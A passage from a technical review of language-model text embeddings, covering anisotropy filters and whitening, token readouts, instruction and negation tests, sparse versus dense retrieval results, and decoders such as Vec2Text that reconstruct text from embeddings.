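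Removing only the bottom end produced 3.1 of the 4.5 points that EmbedFilter gained. The settings for Mistral also suggest that the bottom end matters more. Wu and colleagues shifted the range they kept to start at the 128th of 4,096 directions, so when they kept half, nearly all the directions they discarded came from the bottom. This shift also shows that the best limits vary between models, even though the filter needs no sample texts.

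Frequent tokens may not be the only reason the bottom end is harmful. In LLaMA 2, Cancedda traced the lowest 5% of directions to "attention sinks". Each attention step must distribute a fixed total among the tokens, and when nothing in the text is relevant, much of it goes to the marker at the start. An early layer gives that marker a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the lowest directions, where it attracts attention but has little effect on the next token. When Cancedda removed the signals in these directions early in the 13-billion-parameter model, the model generated repetitive nonsense.

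Filtering a finished embedding can't disrupt attention sinks, which matter only while the model is computing it. But if traces of these signals remain in the embedding, they would affect cosines without reflecting meaning, and removing them would help whether or not they raised the scores of common words. The lowest 5% is only a small part of the half that Wu and colleagues removed. Filtering in narrow bands, from the bottom up, would show how much of the gain comes from that 5%.

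The last row of the ablation table comes closest to testing the frequency explanation. Wu and colleagues chose which directions to remove by how strongly each was linked to frequent tokens, and regarded the result as the upper limit of their approach. It scored 54.19, slightly less than the simple rule of removing both ends. This supports the explanation, since the directions chosen for their link to frequent tokens were harmful. But the simpler rule did at least as well, so the strength of that link does not fully predict which directions are harmful.

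### Comparison with whitening

Whitening is an older cure for anisotropy that makes no use of tokens at all. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a sample of embeddings, decompose the covariance as $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$, and transform each embedding $x$ (written as a row) into

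$$\tilde x = (x - \mu)\, U \Lambda^{-1/2}$$

The new embeddings have a mean of zero, equal variation in every direction and no correlation between directions. Dropping the directions that originally varied least leaves vectors with fewer dimensions. On STS-B, a sentence-similarity dataset, the full 768-dimension version raised BERT's score from 59.0 to 68.2, and a 256-dimension version reached 67.5. On SICK-R, another such dataset, the full version had almost no effect.

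Wu and colleagues applied whitening to Qwen with PromptEOL and kept 448 dimensions. This raised the MTEB average to 53.04, compared with 54.57 for EmbedFilter. Whitening thus achieved about two thirds of EmbedFilter's gain without using any information about which tokens are common. Much of the benefit may come from spreading the embeddings more evenly, and the token scores may be useful for this but not essential. Whitening did better than EmbedFilter on one kind of task, deciding whether two texts match (67.7 against 64.7), but it needed a sample of sentences to compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

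Spreading embeddings completely evenly, as full whitening does, can hurt performance. Ren and colleagues found that full whitening lowered the scores of all five trained embedders by 0.64 to 5.18 points. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports lower classification accuracy for all eight models and seven datasets tested, with a loss of up to 11 points for LLaMA on film reviews. One likely reason is that whitening amplifies the directions with the least variation, which may be mostly noise. Another is that some unevenness is useful. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that a perfectly even spread can conflict with grouping texts into clusters, which classification requires.

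### One direction or a whole subspace

The two interventions support different causal claims. Nie and colleagues estimate one direction from the backbone's embeddings and take the size of the shift from a trained embedder. In their example, lowering the shared component is enough to bring content tokens to the top, so that component was keeping them from ranking higher. This result concerns the readout and doesn't establish that contrastive training improves embeddings by lowering the same component. The weaker performance of the adjusted vectors is evidence against that being the full explanation.

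Wu and colleagues derived a whole subspace from the weights and tested how removing it affected task performance. Removing it helped, while removing an arbitrary half of the entries did not, which is strong evidence that the removed directions interfere with comparisons between a backbone's embeddings. The evidence that they interfere because they favour common words is weaker, since whitening achieves much of the same gain and the most harmful directions are among those with the least effect on token scores overall.

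The two accounts could still describe the same thing. If $u_1$ lies mostly within the directions that EmbedFilter removes, the filter includes a version of the earlier adjustment, and the other directions it removes account for the difference in results. One could measure this overlap, then run MTEB on backbone embeddings with only $u_1$ removed. A score near 54.57 for Qwen would mean that this one shared direction caused most of the loss in performance, while a score near 50.07 would mean that removing common words from the top of the list does little for similarity by itself.

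## Controlled comparisons that change the instruction or the training data

Another way to test a readout is to keep the sentence fixed, change one other thing, and compare the top tokens and similarities before and after. If nothing else differs, that change must have caused any difference in the results. Nie and colleagues did this twice, once by adding an instruction to the text and once by using an embedder with different training data. They used only five sentences in total, so their comparisons illustrate possible effects but can't establish how common they are. Other researchers have run larger tests of instructions and negation, but they mostly measured similarities and search results rather than tokens.

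### An instruction about emotion

Many recent embedders accept an instruction along with the text, so one model can compare texts by topic for one task and by emotion for another. Nie and colleagues used LLM2Vec, one of their eight embedders, to embed each of three sentences about films twice, first alone and then with an instruction to classify its emotion as anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise.

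| Sentence | Top five tokens alone | Top five with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| I really enjoyed the movie last night. | Movie, movie, cinema, movies, watched | Joy, joy, happiness, joy, Love |
| I didn't enjoy the movie last night at all. | movie, Movie, movies, cinema, Mov | sad, Sad, disappointment, disappointed, anger |
| I had a great time watching the film this afternoon. | afternoon, cinema, movie, Movie, movies | joy, Joy, joy, happiness, delight |

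("Joy" can appear more than once because the vocabulary has separate tokens for different capitalisation and for a preceding space.)

The readout evidently depends on both the instruction and the sentence. Some of these emotion words are in the instruction, so their presence alone would prove little, but each sentence got words that suit it, and "delight" and "disappointment" are not among the six options.

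The similarities changed much less neatly than the tokens.

| Pair | Instruction | Top-five tokens in common | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed and didn't enjoy | No | 4 | 0.821 |
| Enjoyed and didn't enjoy | Yes | 0 | 0.814 |
| Enjoyed and had a great time | No | 4 | 0.718 |
| Enjoyed and had a great time | Yes | 4 | 0.829 |

The opposed sentences went from sharing four tokens to sharing none, yet the angle between their embeddings grew only from 34.8° to 35.5°. The two favourable sentences shared four tokens both times, but their similarity rose by 0.111. The instruction changed which sentence was closest to the first one, but only by a margin of 0.015.

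A short readout can therefore greatly overstate how much two embeddings differ. Suppose the embeddings are $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$, where the first entry raises all token scores equally, the second favours "joy" and the third favours "sad". "Joy" tops one list and "sad" the other, but the cosine similarity is 4/5 because the embeddings share the large first entry, which doesn't affect the token ranking.

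Adding the same long instruction to every input could raise all the similarities between the film embeddings, so the small fall of 0.007 might understate their separation by emotion. Embedding an unrelated sentence with and without the instruction would show how much similarities rise in general. Testing an irrelevant instruction of the same length would show whether the question about emotion matters.

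### Similarity and relatedness

For the second comparison, Nie and colleagues embedded "I like apples" and "I dislike apples" with two versions of SGPT that its developer had trained on different data. SGPT-nli was trained on inference data, which consists of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SGPT-msmarco was trained on search queries paired with relevant passages.

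| | SGPT-nli | SGPT-msmarco |
|---|---|---|
| I like apples | apple, apples, Apple, apple, Apple | apple, Apple, Apple, apple, liking |
| I dislike apples | dislike, disliked, hate, hates, apple | dislike, Apple, disliked, apple, Apple |
| Cosine between the two | 0.419 | 0.816 |

Nie and colleagues use the example to distinguish semantic similarity from relatedness, which people often confuse. Two texts are semantically similar if they say the same thing, and related if they are about the same thing. The apple sentences are closely related but opposite in meaning. Training on inference data commonly uses contradictions as non-matches, which pushes such pairs apart. In search training, most non-matches are passages about something else, so this training does little to separate two opinions about apples. Someone searching for opinions about apples would probably want to find both.

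The explanation is plausible, but the two embedders may differ in more than their training data, which Nie and colleagues say is the only difference. The search version's full name ends in "bitfit", a method that trains only a model's bias terms, and the other's does not. The cosines may also be on different scales, and 0.816 would mean little if SGPT-msmarco gave 0.7 to unrelated sentences.

A larger experiment supports the idea that the training data matters. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) further trained MPNet, a small BERT-style embedder, on 248,000 examples. Each example had a sentence, a hedged version (such as "I will probably go to school") as the match, and a negated version as the non-match. The similarity of "Global warming is real" to "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to "There is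 no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The training also lowered the model's retrieval score on MTEB from 43.1 to 35.8.

### Embedding the answer to a question

*Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces InBedder, an embedder that treats the instruction as a question about the text and embeds the expected answer. The texts "I love cats" and "I love dogs" should have close embeddings when the instruction is "Do they love animals?", because the answer is the same for both. The embeddings should move apart when the instruction asks which animals they love, because the answers then differ.

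Peng and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 200,000 passages with questions and answers. They removed function words from the answers, leaving about three words on average. The embedding is the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. This resembles a one-word prompt, except that the question varies and training keeps the answer short. Since the training task was to predict words and not to compare texts, the top token of an InBedder embedding should be the start of the answer by design. (LLM2Vec-Gen, a later embedder, also represents a response instead of the text itself.)

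They also devised three tests of whether an embedder follows instructions. InstructSTSB has sentence pairs that count as the same or different depending on the instruction. In the intent and emotion test, a message shares its intent with one text and its emotion with another, and the instruction determines which of the two should be closer to it. The news test groups the same articles by topic and then by location.

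| Embedder | InstructSTSB | Intent and emotion | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large, no instruction | 0.0 | 30.2 | 50.1 | 26.8 |
| Instructor-large | −15.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 27.6 |
| InBedder (Llama-2-7B), full answers | 21.1 | 83.6 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| InBedder (Llama-2-7B), function words removed | 22.1 | 89.7 | 64.7 | 58.8 |

Instructor, an earlier embedder, was trained contrastively on texts paired with instructions. Its score of 48.0 doesn't show that it followed them, because an embedder that ignores the instruction can score up to 50%. Such an embedder gets a share $p$ of the triplets right for intent and $1-p$ for emotion, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$.

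InBedder scored slightly lower than Instructor on four ordinary embedding tasks (59.5 against 62.3). It must also re-embed the whole collection for every new question, which makes it too slow for large-scale search.

Peng and colleagues used the generated answers to label groups of similar texts. In the least mixed of four groups of professor reviews, 327 of 383 reviews were about personal qualities, and the most distinctive answer words included "teaching" and "personality". In the most mixed group, the top word was "difficulty", although fewer than half of the reviews (338 of 816) were about how hard the course was.

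### How well current embedders follow instructions

In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) ran the same tests on newer models. On their scale for intent and emotion, 100 means ignoring the instruction and 200 means always following it. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 190 on this scale but only −1.7 on InstructSTSB, where every sentence pair has its own instruction. Luo and Chatziafratis suspect that training with one instruction per task teaches the model to shift all of the task's embeddings instead of picking out the words that matter.

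They also found a way to make embedders that take no instructions respond to a question. A chat model reads the text and the question, and its attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the embedding. On news articles, a probe identified the country with 94 to 96% accuracy before this change, and its accuracy moved by about a point or less afterwards, but the score for grouping articles by country rose by 15 to 27 points. The information was already in the embeddings but had too little influence on similarity. The same could be true of the film sentences, where "joy" may have risen to the top without the vector gaining any information about emotion.

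Search tests allow a stricter control, because the collection can include texts that match the query's meaning but not the instruction. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested eight embedders with about 50 instructions, which they added only to the query. Relevant instructions did better overall, but unrelated ones often did just as well. On science questions, a string of random letters was among the best instructions for one 8-billion-parameter model.

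They then added a paraphrase of each question to the collection. An embedder that follows an instruction to find the answer should rank the answer above the paraphrase. The table shows how often Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the correct passage first on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

| Added to the collection | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 70.6% |
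| Unrelated questions | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| Paraphrases of the questions | 1.4% | 47.0% |

The further training included paraphrased questions as non-matches. When Myntti and colleagues trained the model on the same data without them, it did not improve on the paraphrase test. This is a much cleaner comparison of training data than the apple example. Not every embedder has this weakness. In a translation task where the collection included English paraphrases, two of the eight embedders still ranked the correct translation first about 95% of the time in their best runs.

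### Negation

Negation is difficult for embedders because adding "not" changes the meaning of a sentence but few of its words. The NevIR benchmark has pairs of documents that differ mainly in a negation, with one query for each document. An embedder must rank the right document first for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that embedders built on large language models scored between 11.8% and 39.0%, with GritLM scoring highest. A model that ranks the same document first for both queries gets one query right but no credit for the pair, so it can score below chance.

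Results depend heavily on the test. The embedder gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored only 19.0% on NevIR. It scored 81.8% in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), where the task was to choose a sentence's paraphrase from three candidates containing negations and antonyms (chance is 33%). Cao also gave more weight to the vector entries that best separated paraphrases from negations. With weights learned from 200 examples, the average accuracy of three embedders built on large language models rose from 65.1% to 77.0%. The embeddings therefore already contained some information about negation, but plain cosine similarity gave it too little weight.

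*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested instructions to find arguments that support or attack a claim. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but had the wrong stance. Removing a word such as "attacking" from the instruction raised the similarity of these arguments by only 0.036 on average, so the model had barely used the word. Fine-tuning increased that effect to 0.238 and cut the error rate to 2%, but on another test set it also raised the share of arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

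*MOLDCAST* (2026) gives a geometric reason why plain cosine cannot single out contradictions. A text that contradicts a claim also contradicts every paraphrase of it. If contradictions had to lie close to the texts they contradict, the claim, the paraphrase and the contradiction would all be close together, and a search would return the paraphrase as readily as the contradiction. Putting an instruction only in the query avoids this because the query's embedding can then move away from the claim's.

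### A proper test

The main uncontrolled factor in the film example is word overlap. The opposed sentences share most of their words, while the two favourable ones share almost none and describe different times of day. These differences may be why the opposed pair has the higher similarity without the instruction.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) used 80 sentence pairs and nine embedder configurations to measure how misleading such comparisons can be. Frias calculated the chance that a pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a pair with opposite meanings, where 0.5 is guessing. When the opposites had similar wording and the paraphrases did not, this chance was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests. When the wording was balanced, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The study is small, but its design would suit the film example, with four variants of each sentence.

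| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | I truly enjoyed the movie last night. | Yesterday evening's film was a delight. |
| Opposite meaning | I hardly enjoyed the movie last night. | Yesterday evening's film was a dreary waste of time. |

A proper test would need several hundred such sets. With 400, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 is about five points. Researchers should embed each sentence without an instruction, with several wordings of the emotion instruction, with an unrelated instruction of the same length, and with random letters. At least one wording should name no emotions, so that "joy" in the readout cannot come from the instruction. Researchers should decide in advance which tokens count as emotion words, and report token scores as well as ranks. They should also compare every similarity score with the scores for unrelated sentences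 under the same instruction.

To test the effect of training data, researchers would train copies of one backbone with the same method and number of examples, repeating each run with several random seeds. One copy would learn from search data, another from natural language inference data with contradictions as non-matches, and a third from the same inference data with random non-matches. If only the second copy separated "I like apples" from "I dislike apples", the contradictions would be responsible, rather than inference data in general.

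## Retrieval tests of how much the decoded tokens carry

A search test can show how much of an embedding's useful content the decoded tokens hold, which counting how many of them occur in the text cannot. If they hold most of it, a search engine should still find the right documents when it keeps only the tokens and discards the rest of the vector. Ram and colleagues' repair for token amnesia instead added word information to the vector.

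### Replacing the vector with its top tokens

Nie and colleagues turned two of their eight embedders, LLM2Vec and GritLM, into a word-based search method without further training. Each document keeps the scores of its top $K$ tokens, and every other token gets zero:

$$s_d(t) = \begin{cases} w_t \cdot h_d & \text{if } t \text{ is in the top } K \text{ for document } d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

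The query becomes a set of tokens $Q$, made up of the tokens in its text and the top $M$ tokens from its own readout. The document's score is the sum of its weights for those tokens:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in Q} s_d(t)$$

In the three-dimensional example, with $K = 2$, the horse text keeps "the" (6) and "horse" (4.3). The query "riding" would score 0 against it, or 4.3 if the query's readout adds "horse".

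A sparse vector is mostly zeros, unlike an ordinary embedding, which is called dense. A search engine can store sparse vectors as a list of documents for each token and look up only the tokens in the query.

Nie and colleagues compared their method with BM25, the older word-matching formula, and with SPLADEv2, a BERT model trained to produce sparse vectors. Doshi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Mistral-SPLADE*, give SPLADE's formula. If $\ell_{i,t}$ is the score of token $t$ at position $i$ of the text, the token's weight is

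$$s(t) = \max_i \, \log\bigl(1 + \max(0, \ell_{i,t})\bigr)$$

SPLADE's training also penalises non-zero weights, so each text ends up with relatively few of them.

The four test sets cover financial questions (FiQA), medical questions (NFCorpus), scientific claims (SciFact) and counterarguments (ArguAna). The scores are nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

| Method | FiQA | NFCorpus | SciFact | ArguAna |
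|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.6 | 32.5 | 66.5 | 31.5 |
| SPLADEv2 | – | 33.4 | 69.3 | 47.9 |
| LLM2Vec, dense | 53.1 | 39.3 | 78.9 | 57.5 |
| LLM2Vec, tokens | 40.4 | 32.6 | 66.9 | 48.1 |
| Share kept | 76% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| GritLM, dense | 60.0 | 40.9 | 79.2 | 63.2 |
| GritLM, tokens | – | 33.6 | 70.3 | 52.6 |
| Share kept | – | 82% | 89% | 83% |

The abstract's figure of 80% is therefore about right on average, but it should be compared with a baseline. BM25 doesn't use the embedding, yet it reaches 83% of dense LLM2Vec's score on NFCorpus and 84% on SciFact. It is more informative to measure how much of the dense embedder's lead over BM25 the decoded tokens retain. For LLM2Vec, this is 57% on FiQA and 64% on ArguAna, but only 1% on NFCorpus and 3% on SciFact. For GritLM, it is 13% on NFCorpus, 30% on SciFact and 67% on ArguAna. Matching BM25 is still an achievement, because BM25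 has the document's full text and the token method has only what it can decode from one vector.

Nie and colleagues also describe their method as outperforming both baselines. GritLM's tokens do score higher than SPLADEv2 on the three datasets in the table that allow the comparison, but LLM2Vec's tokens score lower on NFCorpus and SciFact and lead by only 0.2 points on ArguAna.

Some of these margins are too small to trust, because Nie and colleagues tried twelve combinations of $K$ and $M$ on the test data and reported the best. The resulting bias is probably modest, since changing $K$ made little difference. But it could easily account for LLM2Vec's leads of 0.1 and 0.4 points over BM25.

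### How many tokens and how much computation

In the experiments, $K$ ranged from 1,000 to 3,000, although the paper's title refers to "several tokens". Each document therefore kept 3% to 9% of the 32,000-token vocabulary of Mistral, the backbone of both embedders. Most of the documents have far fewer than 1,000 distinct words. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the ten-token lists that people read. A run with $K$ at 10, 50 and 100 would have tested those directly.

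With a large $K$, the method is also closer to dense search than it looks. If $K$ covered the whole vocabulary, the score would be

$$\sum_{t \in Q} w_t \cdot h_d = \Bigl(\sum_{t \in Q} w_t\Bigr) \cdot h_d$$

This is an ordinary dense search that keeps the document's embedding intact but replaces the query's embedding with a sum of token vectors. The experiment may therefore mainly measure how well a bag of tokens can stand in for the query. Running this dense version would show how much of the loss comes from the query and how much from cutting the documents down to $K$ tokens.

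Not all of the query's tokens come from its embedding either, since $Q$ includes the words the user typed. The decoded tokens do seem to help, because scores generally rose as $M$ increased from 25, although on FiQA and NFCorpus they peaked at $M = 75$.

Nie and colleagues put the computation at about 13% of dense search. The figure comes from dividing the non-zero entries by the operations in a dot product of 4,096-number vectors:

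$$\frac{M + K}{2d} = \frac{100 + 1{,}000}{2 \times 4{,}096} \approx 13.4\%$$

At $K = 3{,}000$ it would be 38%. More importantly, it covers only the matching step, and the query still has to pass through a model with 7 billion parameters. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, a 20-token query needs about 280 billion operations. Matching its dense vector against all 57,638 FiQA documents needs less than half a billion, so the saving is negligible for a collection of that size, though it matters more for collections of many millions of documents.

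*LightRetriever* (2025) builds its sparse query vector by counting the query's tokens, without running a model, while the document's weights come from the language model's output layer. Contrastive training therefore has to teach the model to give weight in the document vector to any related words that the query lacks.

### A vector and token scores from the same prompt

PromptReps, a 2024 method by Zhuang and colleagues, gets both a dense and a sparse vector from a single prompt. The prompt asks the model to represent a query or passage with one lowercase word, and it supplies the start of the reply, "The word is" followed by an opening quotation mark. The last hidden state is the dense vector. Applying the same logarithm as SPLADE to the next-token scores gives the sparse vector.

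PromptReps filters out function words, punctuation and word fragments. It also gives weight only to tokens that occur in the text, according to *Leveraging Decoder Architectures for Learned Sparse Retrieval* (Qiao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The decoded scores therefore determine how much each word counts, but not which words are eligible. This makes PromptReps a weaker test of the readout than Nie and colleagues' method, in which a document's words must score high enough to reach the top $K$.

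In *DiffRetriever*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran PromptReps on two models, before and after contrastive training on MS MARCO. For the combined score, they rescaled the dense and sparse scores to the same range and averaged them. The table gives the average nDCG@10 on seven BEIR datasets, where BM25 scores 47.2.

| Model | Stage | Vector | Tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Before training | 41.2 | 42.1 | 50.3 |
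| Llama 3, 8 billion | After training | 65.1 | 51.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Before training | 32.1 | 40.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | After training | 65.7 | 52.0 | 63.2 |

Before training, the tokens retrieve better than the vector they come from. They can't contain more of the model's information than the vector does, because the token scores are the vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. Some of the advantage must come from the filter, which brings in the words of the text. The rest suggests that a plain dot product uses an untrained vector poorly, which fits with EmbedFilter's retrieval gains from deleting directions. Combining the two retrieval scores adds eight points for Llama and lifts it above BM25, which neither score beats alone.

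After training, the order reversed, with the vector ahead of the tokens, and combining their scores hurt retrieval. In Llama, the vector gained 24 points and the tokens gained 9, even though the training loss included both scores. So most of what training added to search was something the token comparison couldn't use. The tokens' share of the dense score was 79% in both models, very close to Nie and colleagues' figure, although the two studies used different filters and training and shared only three datasets.

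The same design works for page images. *DocRetriever* (2026) adds "in one word" to the prompt of a model that reads them, then combines the hidden state with the token scores. The phrase made the token scores more concentrated, so the system gets searchable words from a page without a separate text-extraction step.

### Several positions instead of one

The hidden state at a single position may not capture a long text or one with many aspects. PromptReps can ask the model for a few words and use the hidden state behind each one, but this did not reliably help. With up to 20 generated tokens, the combined score went from 50.3 to 50.0 for Llama and from 44.1 to 44.6 for Qwen. It also took 275 to 300 milliseconds per query, because the model generates tokens one at a time.

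Wang and colleagues replaced this with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in many masked positions at once and can use words on both sides. DiffRetriever adds a fixed number of masked positions after the prompt and reads them all in a single pass, which cuts the time to between 16 and 20 milliseconds. Each position gives a hidden state and a list of token scores. For the dense score, each of the query's $K_q$ vectors finds its best match among the passage's $K_p$ vectors:

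$$\text{score}(q,p) = \frac{1}{K_q} \sum_{i=1}^{K_q} \max_{j} \; h^q_i \cdot h^p_j$$

For the sparse score, each token keeps its highest weight from any position.

The researchers chose the numbers of positions using MS MARCO training data. Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5, uses 4 for a query and 16 for a passage. LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, uses 4 for each. These are the averages on the same seven datasets.

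| Model and positions | Stage | Vectors | Tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, 1 and 1 | Before training | 31.1 | 21.9 | 33.1 |
| Dream, 4 and 16 | Before training | 42.7 | 37.6 | 47.6 |
| LLaDA, 1 and 1 | Before training | 44.6 | 43.2 | 51.0 |
| LLaDA, 4 and 4 | Before training | 49.7 | 45.1 | 53.9 |
| Dream, 1 and 1 | After training | 65.4 | 51.5 | 62.9 |
| Dream, 4 and 16 | After training | 67.1 | 53.7 | 64.7 |
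| LLaDA, 1 and 1 | After training | 64.3 | 50.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaDA, 4 and 4 | After training | 64.5 | 52.3 | 62.6 |

Extra positions help a lot before training. The best-match rule accounts for only part of this, because averaging the positions into one vector also beat using a single position. After training, the gain in the dense score shrinks to 1.7 points for Dream and 0.2 for LLaDA, so a trained model can evidently fit nearly everything needed for these searches into one vector. Even with the extra positions, the tokens still reach only about 80% of the dense score. The extra positions also increase the size of Dream's index for MS MARCO from 47 to 742 gibibytes before compression.

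Longer queries tend to benefit from more positions. The best number for each query, chosen in hindsight, rose from about 2 for the shortest queries to about 8 for the longest, though the correlation was only about 0.3.

DiffRetriever normally does not choose a word at any of its positions. In one variant, the model put tokens in the positions it was most confident about, then ran again to process the rest. Without training, this lowered the dense average from 42.7 to 30.9 for Dream and from 49.7 to 38.5 for LLaDA.

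### Examples whose words hardly matter

In *Effective Dense Retrieval using Only In-Context Examples*, Jedidi, Ali and colleagues (2026) put ten examples before a PromptReps-style prompt without changing the model. Each example in their method, RICE, contains a query, a document and the word PromptReps produced for the document. They used only the dense vector and measured Recall@100, the share of relevant documents in the first 100 results.

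RICE raised average recall across ten BEIR datasets from 50.3% to 53.9% with Qwen3-8B and from 53.4% to 55.8% with Qwen3.5-9B. BM25 reached 50.4%, and the contrastively trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 64.5%.

They then tampered with the example words. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on NFCorpus.

| Words in the examples | Recall@100 (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 30.5 |
| The original words | 34.3 |
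| The original words, shuffled among the examples | 35.5 |
| Blank | 34.3 |
| "Feather" every time | 34.5 |
| "Orange" every time | 32.6 |
| Ten different unrelated words | 26.8 |

Wrong or missing words worked as well as the right ones, and only a varied list of unrelated words lowered performance much. Matching queries to the right documents hardly mattered either. Random pairs from the same collection reached 34.6%, while matched pairs from a news collection reached only 31.2%. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the model the collection's language.

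The blank condition is the most interesting for the readout. Its example replies end straight after the opening quotation mark. A model that copied this pattern would end its reply there too, so its top token could be an end marker while its vector remained just as good for search. Jedidi and colleagues don't report the top tokens. Decoding them would show whether a vector can work just as well for search without giving a readable answer.

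### Models trained to produce token scores

The readout might fall short because a list of vocabulary tokens is a poor format for meaning, or because nobody trained the embedding to work in that format. Models trained to produce token scores help distinguish these explanations.

The format performs poorly without training. Qiao and colleagues gave each token its highest score from any position in the text. They measured the mean reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage on MS MARCO, multiplied by 100. OPT-2.7B scored 13.7 when restricted to tokens in the text, compared with 18.8 for BM25. Flan-T5-xl, an encoder-decoder model, scored 3.7 under the same restriction and 1.3 when its top 1,000 tokens could include words from outside the text. The added tokens included "ray", "s" and "mil". Decoded tokens from an untrained model can therefore be mostly noise, whereas the expansion words from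 Nie and colleagues' trained embedders generally helped.

With training, the result depends on how many positions supply the token scores. Qiao and colleagues trained the smaller Flan-T5-base to produce sparse vectors in two ways. It scored 30.4 when all the token scores came from a single hidden state and 36.8 when they came from every position. Drawing the whole list of words from one vector therefore limits retrieval, even when the model is trained to produce that list.

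Zeng, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Scaling Sparse and Dense Retrieval in Decoder-Only LLMs*, came closest to a fair comparison of the two formats. They trained Llama 3 models on the same data with the same compute budget, some to produce dense vectors by mean pooling and others sparse vectors from all positions. With contrastive training alone, the sparse version scored higher on 13 BEIR datasets at every model size, with 49.6 against 43.5 at 1 billion parameters and 55.7 against 53.4 at 8 billion. On MS MARCO, which supplied the training data, the two formats performed similarly.

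Doshi and colleagues trained a sparse version of Mistral, which allows a rough comparison on the four datasets that Nie and colleagues used.

| Method | FiQA | NFCorpus | SciFact | ArguAna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec, tokens | 40.4 | 32.6 | 66.9 | 48.1 |
| LLM2Vec, dense | 53.1 | 39.3 | 78.9 | 57.5 |
| Mistral trained for sparse output | 57.7 | 42.3 | 77.2 | 56.2 |

The models' training data differ, and dense LLM2Vec leads 57.6 to 55.1 across all 13 datasets in the comparison, helped by having trained on data from some of them. Even so, token scores can support search about as well as a dense vector when a model learns to produce them.

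### The gap between token and vector scores

It is tempting to read the missing 20% as the part of an embedding's meaning that words can't express. The mathematics rules out the simplest version of this. The full list of token scores is $s = Wh$, where $W$ is the unembedding matrix. Mistral's list has 32,000 scores and its embedding only 4,096 numbers, so unless some columns of $W$ are redundant, the list determines the embedding exactly:

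$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top s$$

The complete readout contains all the information in the vector. Any information that the retrieval test misses must be either outside the top $K$ or present in the scores in a form that the matching rule doesn't use.

Search scores could change even if a system kept every token for both texts. The dot product of two complete lists is

$$s_q \cdot s_d = h_q^\top W^\top W h_d = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 \,(q_j \cdot h_q)(q_j \cdot h_d)$$

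where $q_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the singular directions and values of $W$ that EmbedFilter uses. Directions with a strong effect on the token scores now count for more, and the others for less. In the three-dimensional example, the cosine between the horse and banking texts is 0.85 for the embeddings and 0.87 for their complete score lists, although no information has been lost. Contrastive training tunes the original dot product, so any other rule starts at a disadvantage.

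The part of the retrieval score that the decoded tokens preserve is also limited evidence that they carry a text's meaning. Most of these tests count a document as relevant if it covers the right subject, which a bag of tokens can capture without word order, negation or the direction of a relationship. Running the token method on NevIR, the negation benchmark, would be a harder test.

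## Trained decoders that turn a vector back into sentences

A trained decoder is a language model that has learned from many examples to turn an embedding into text. It writes whole sentences, so it can distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog, which a token readout can't do because it is a list without grammar.

A decoder has also learned what texts usually look like, and its output mixes this knowledge with what it extracts from the vector. Bayes' rule describes the ideal mixture:

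$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{vector}) \propto p(\text{vector} \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{text})$$

Suppose dogs chase cats four times as often as cats chase dogs in the training texts, and the evidence the decoder extracts from a vector favours the cat as the chaser by two to one. The combined odds are still two to one for the dog. If the cat was the chaser in the original text, a decoder that picks the likeliest text will write the wrong sentence, and the wording won't show any doubt. The token readout is biased towards common tokens, but it doesn't fill in missing information to produce a well-formed sentence.

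### Guessing, embedding and correcting

Early decoders wrote their text in one attempt. GEIA, a 2023 method that *ctELM* (2026) describes, feeds the embedding to GPT-2 in place of the first token. In tests on 32-token Wikipedia passages by Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, a decoder of this kind recovered none of them exactly. Their own method, Vec2Text, exploits the fact that anyone who can run the embedder can check a guess by embedding it. If $\phi$ is the embedder and $e$ the target embedding, the aim is to find

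$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so Vec2Text uses two trained models of about 235 million parameters each.

1. The first model converts the target embedding into 16 input vectors and writes a guess.
2. The embedder embeds the guess.
3. The second model receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
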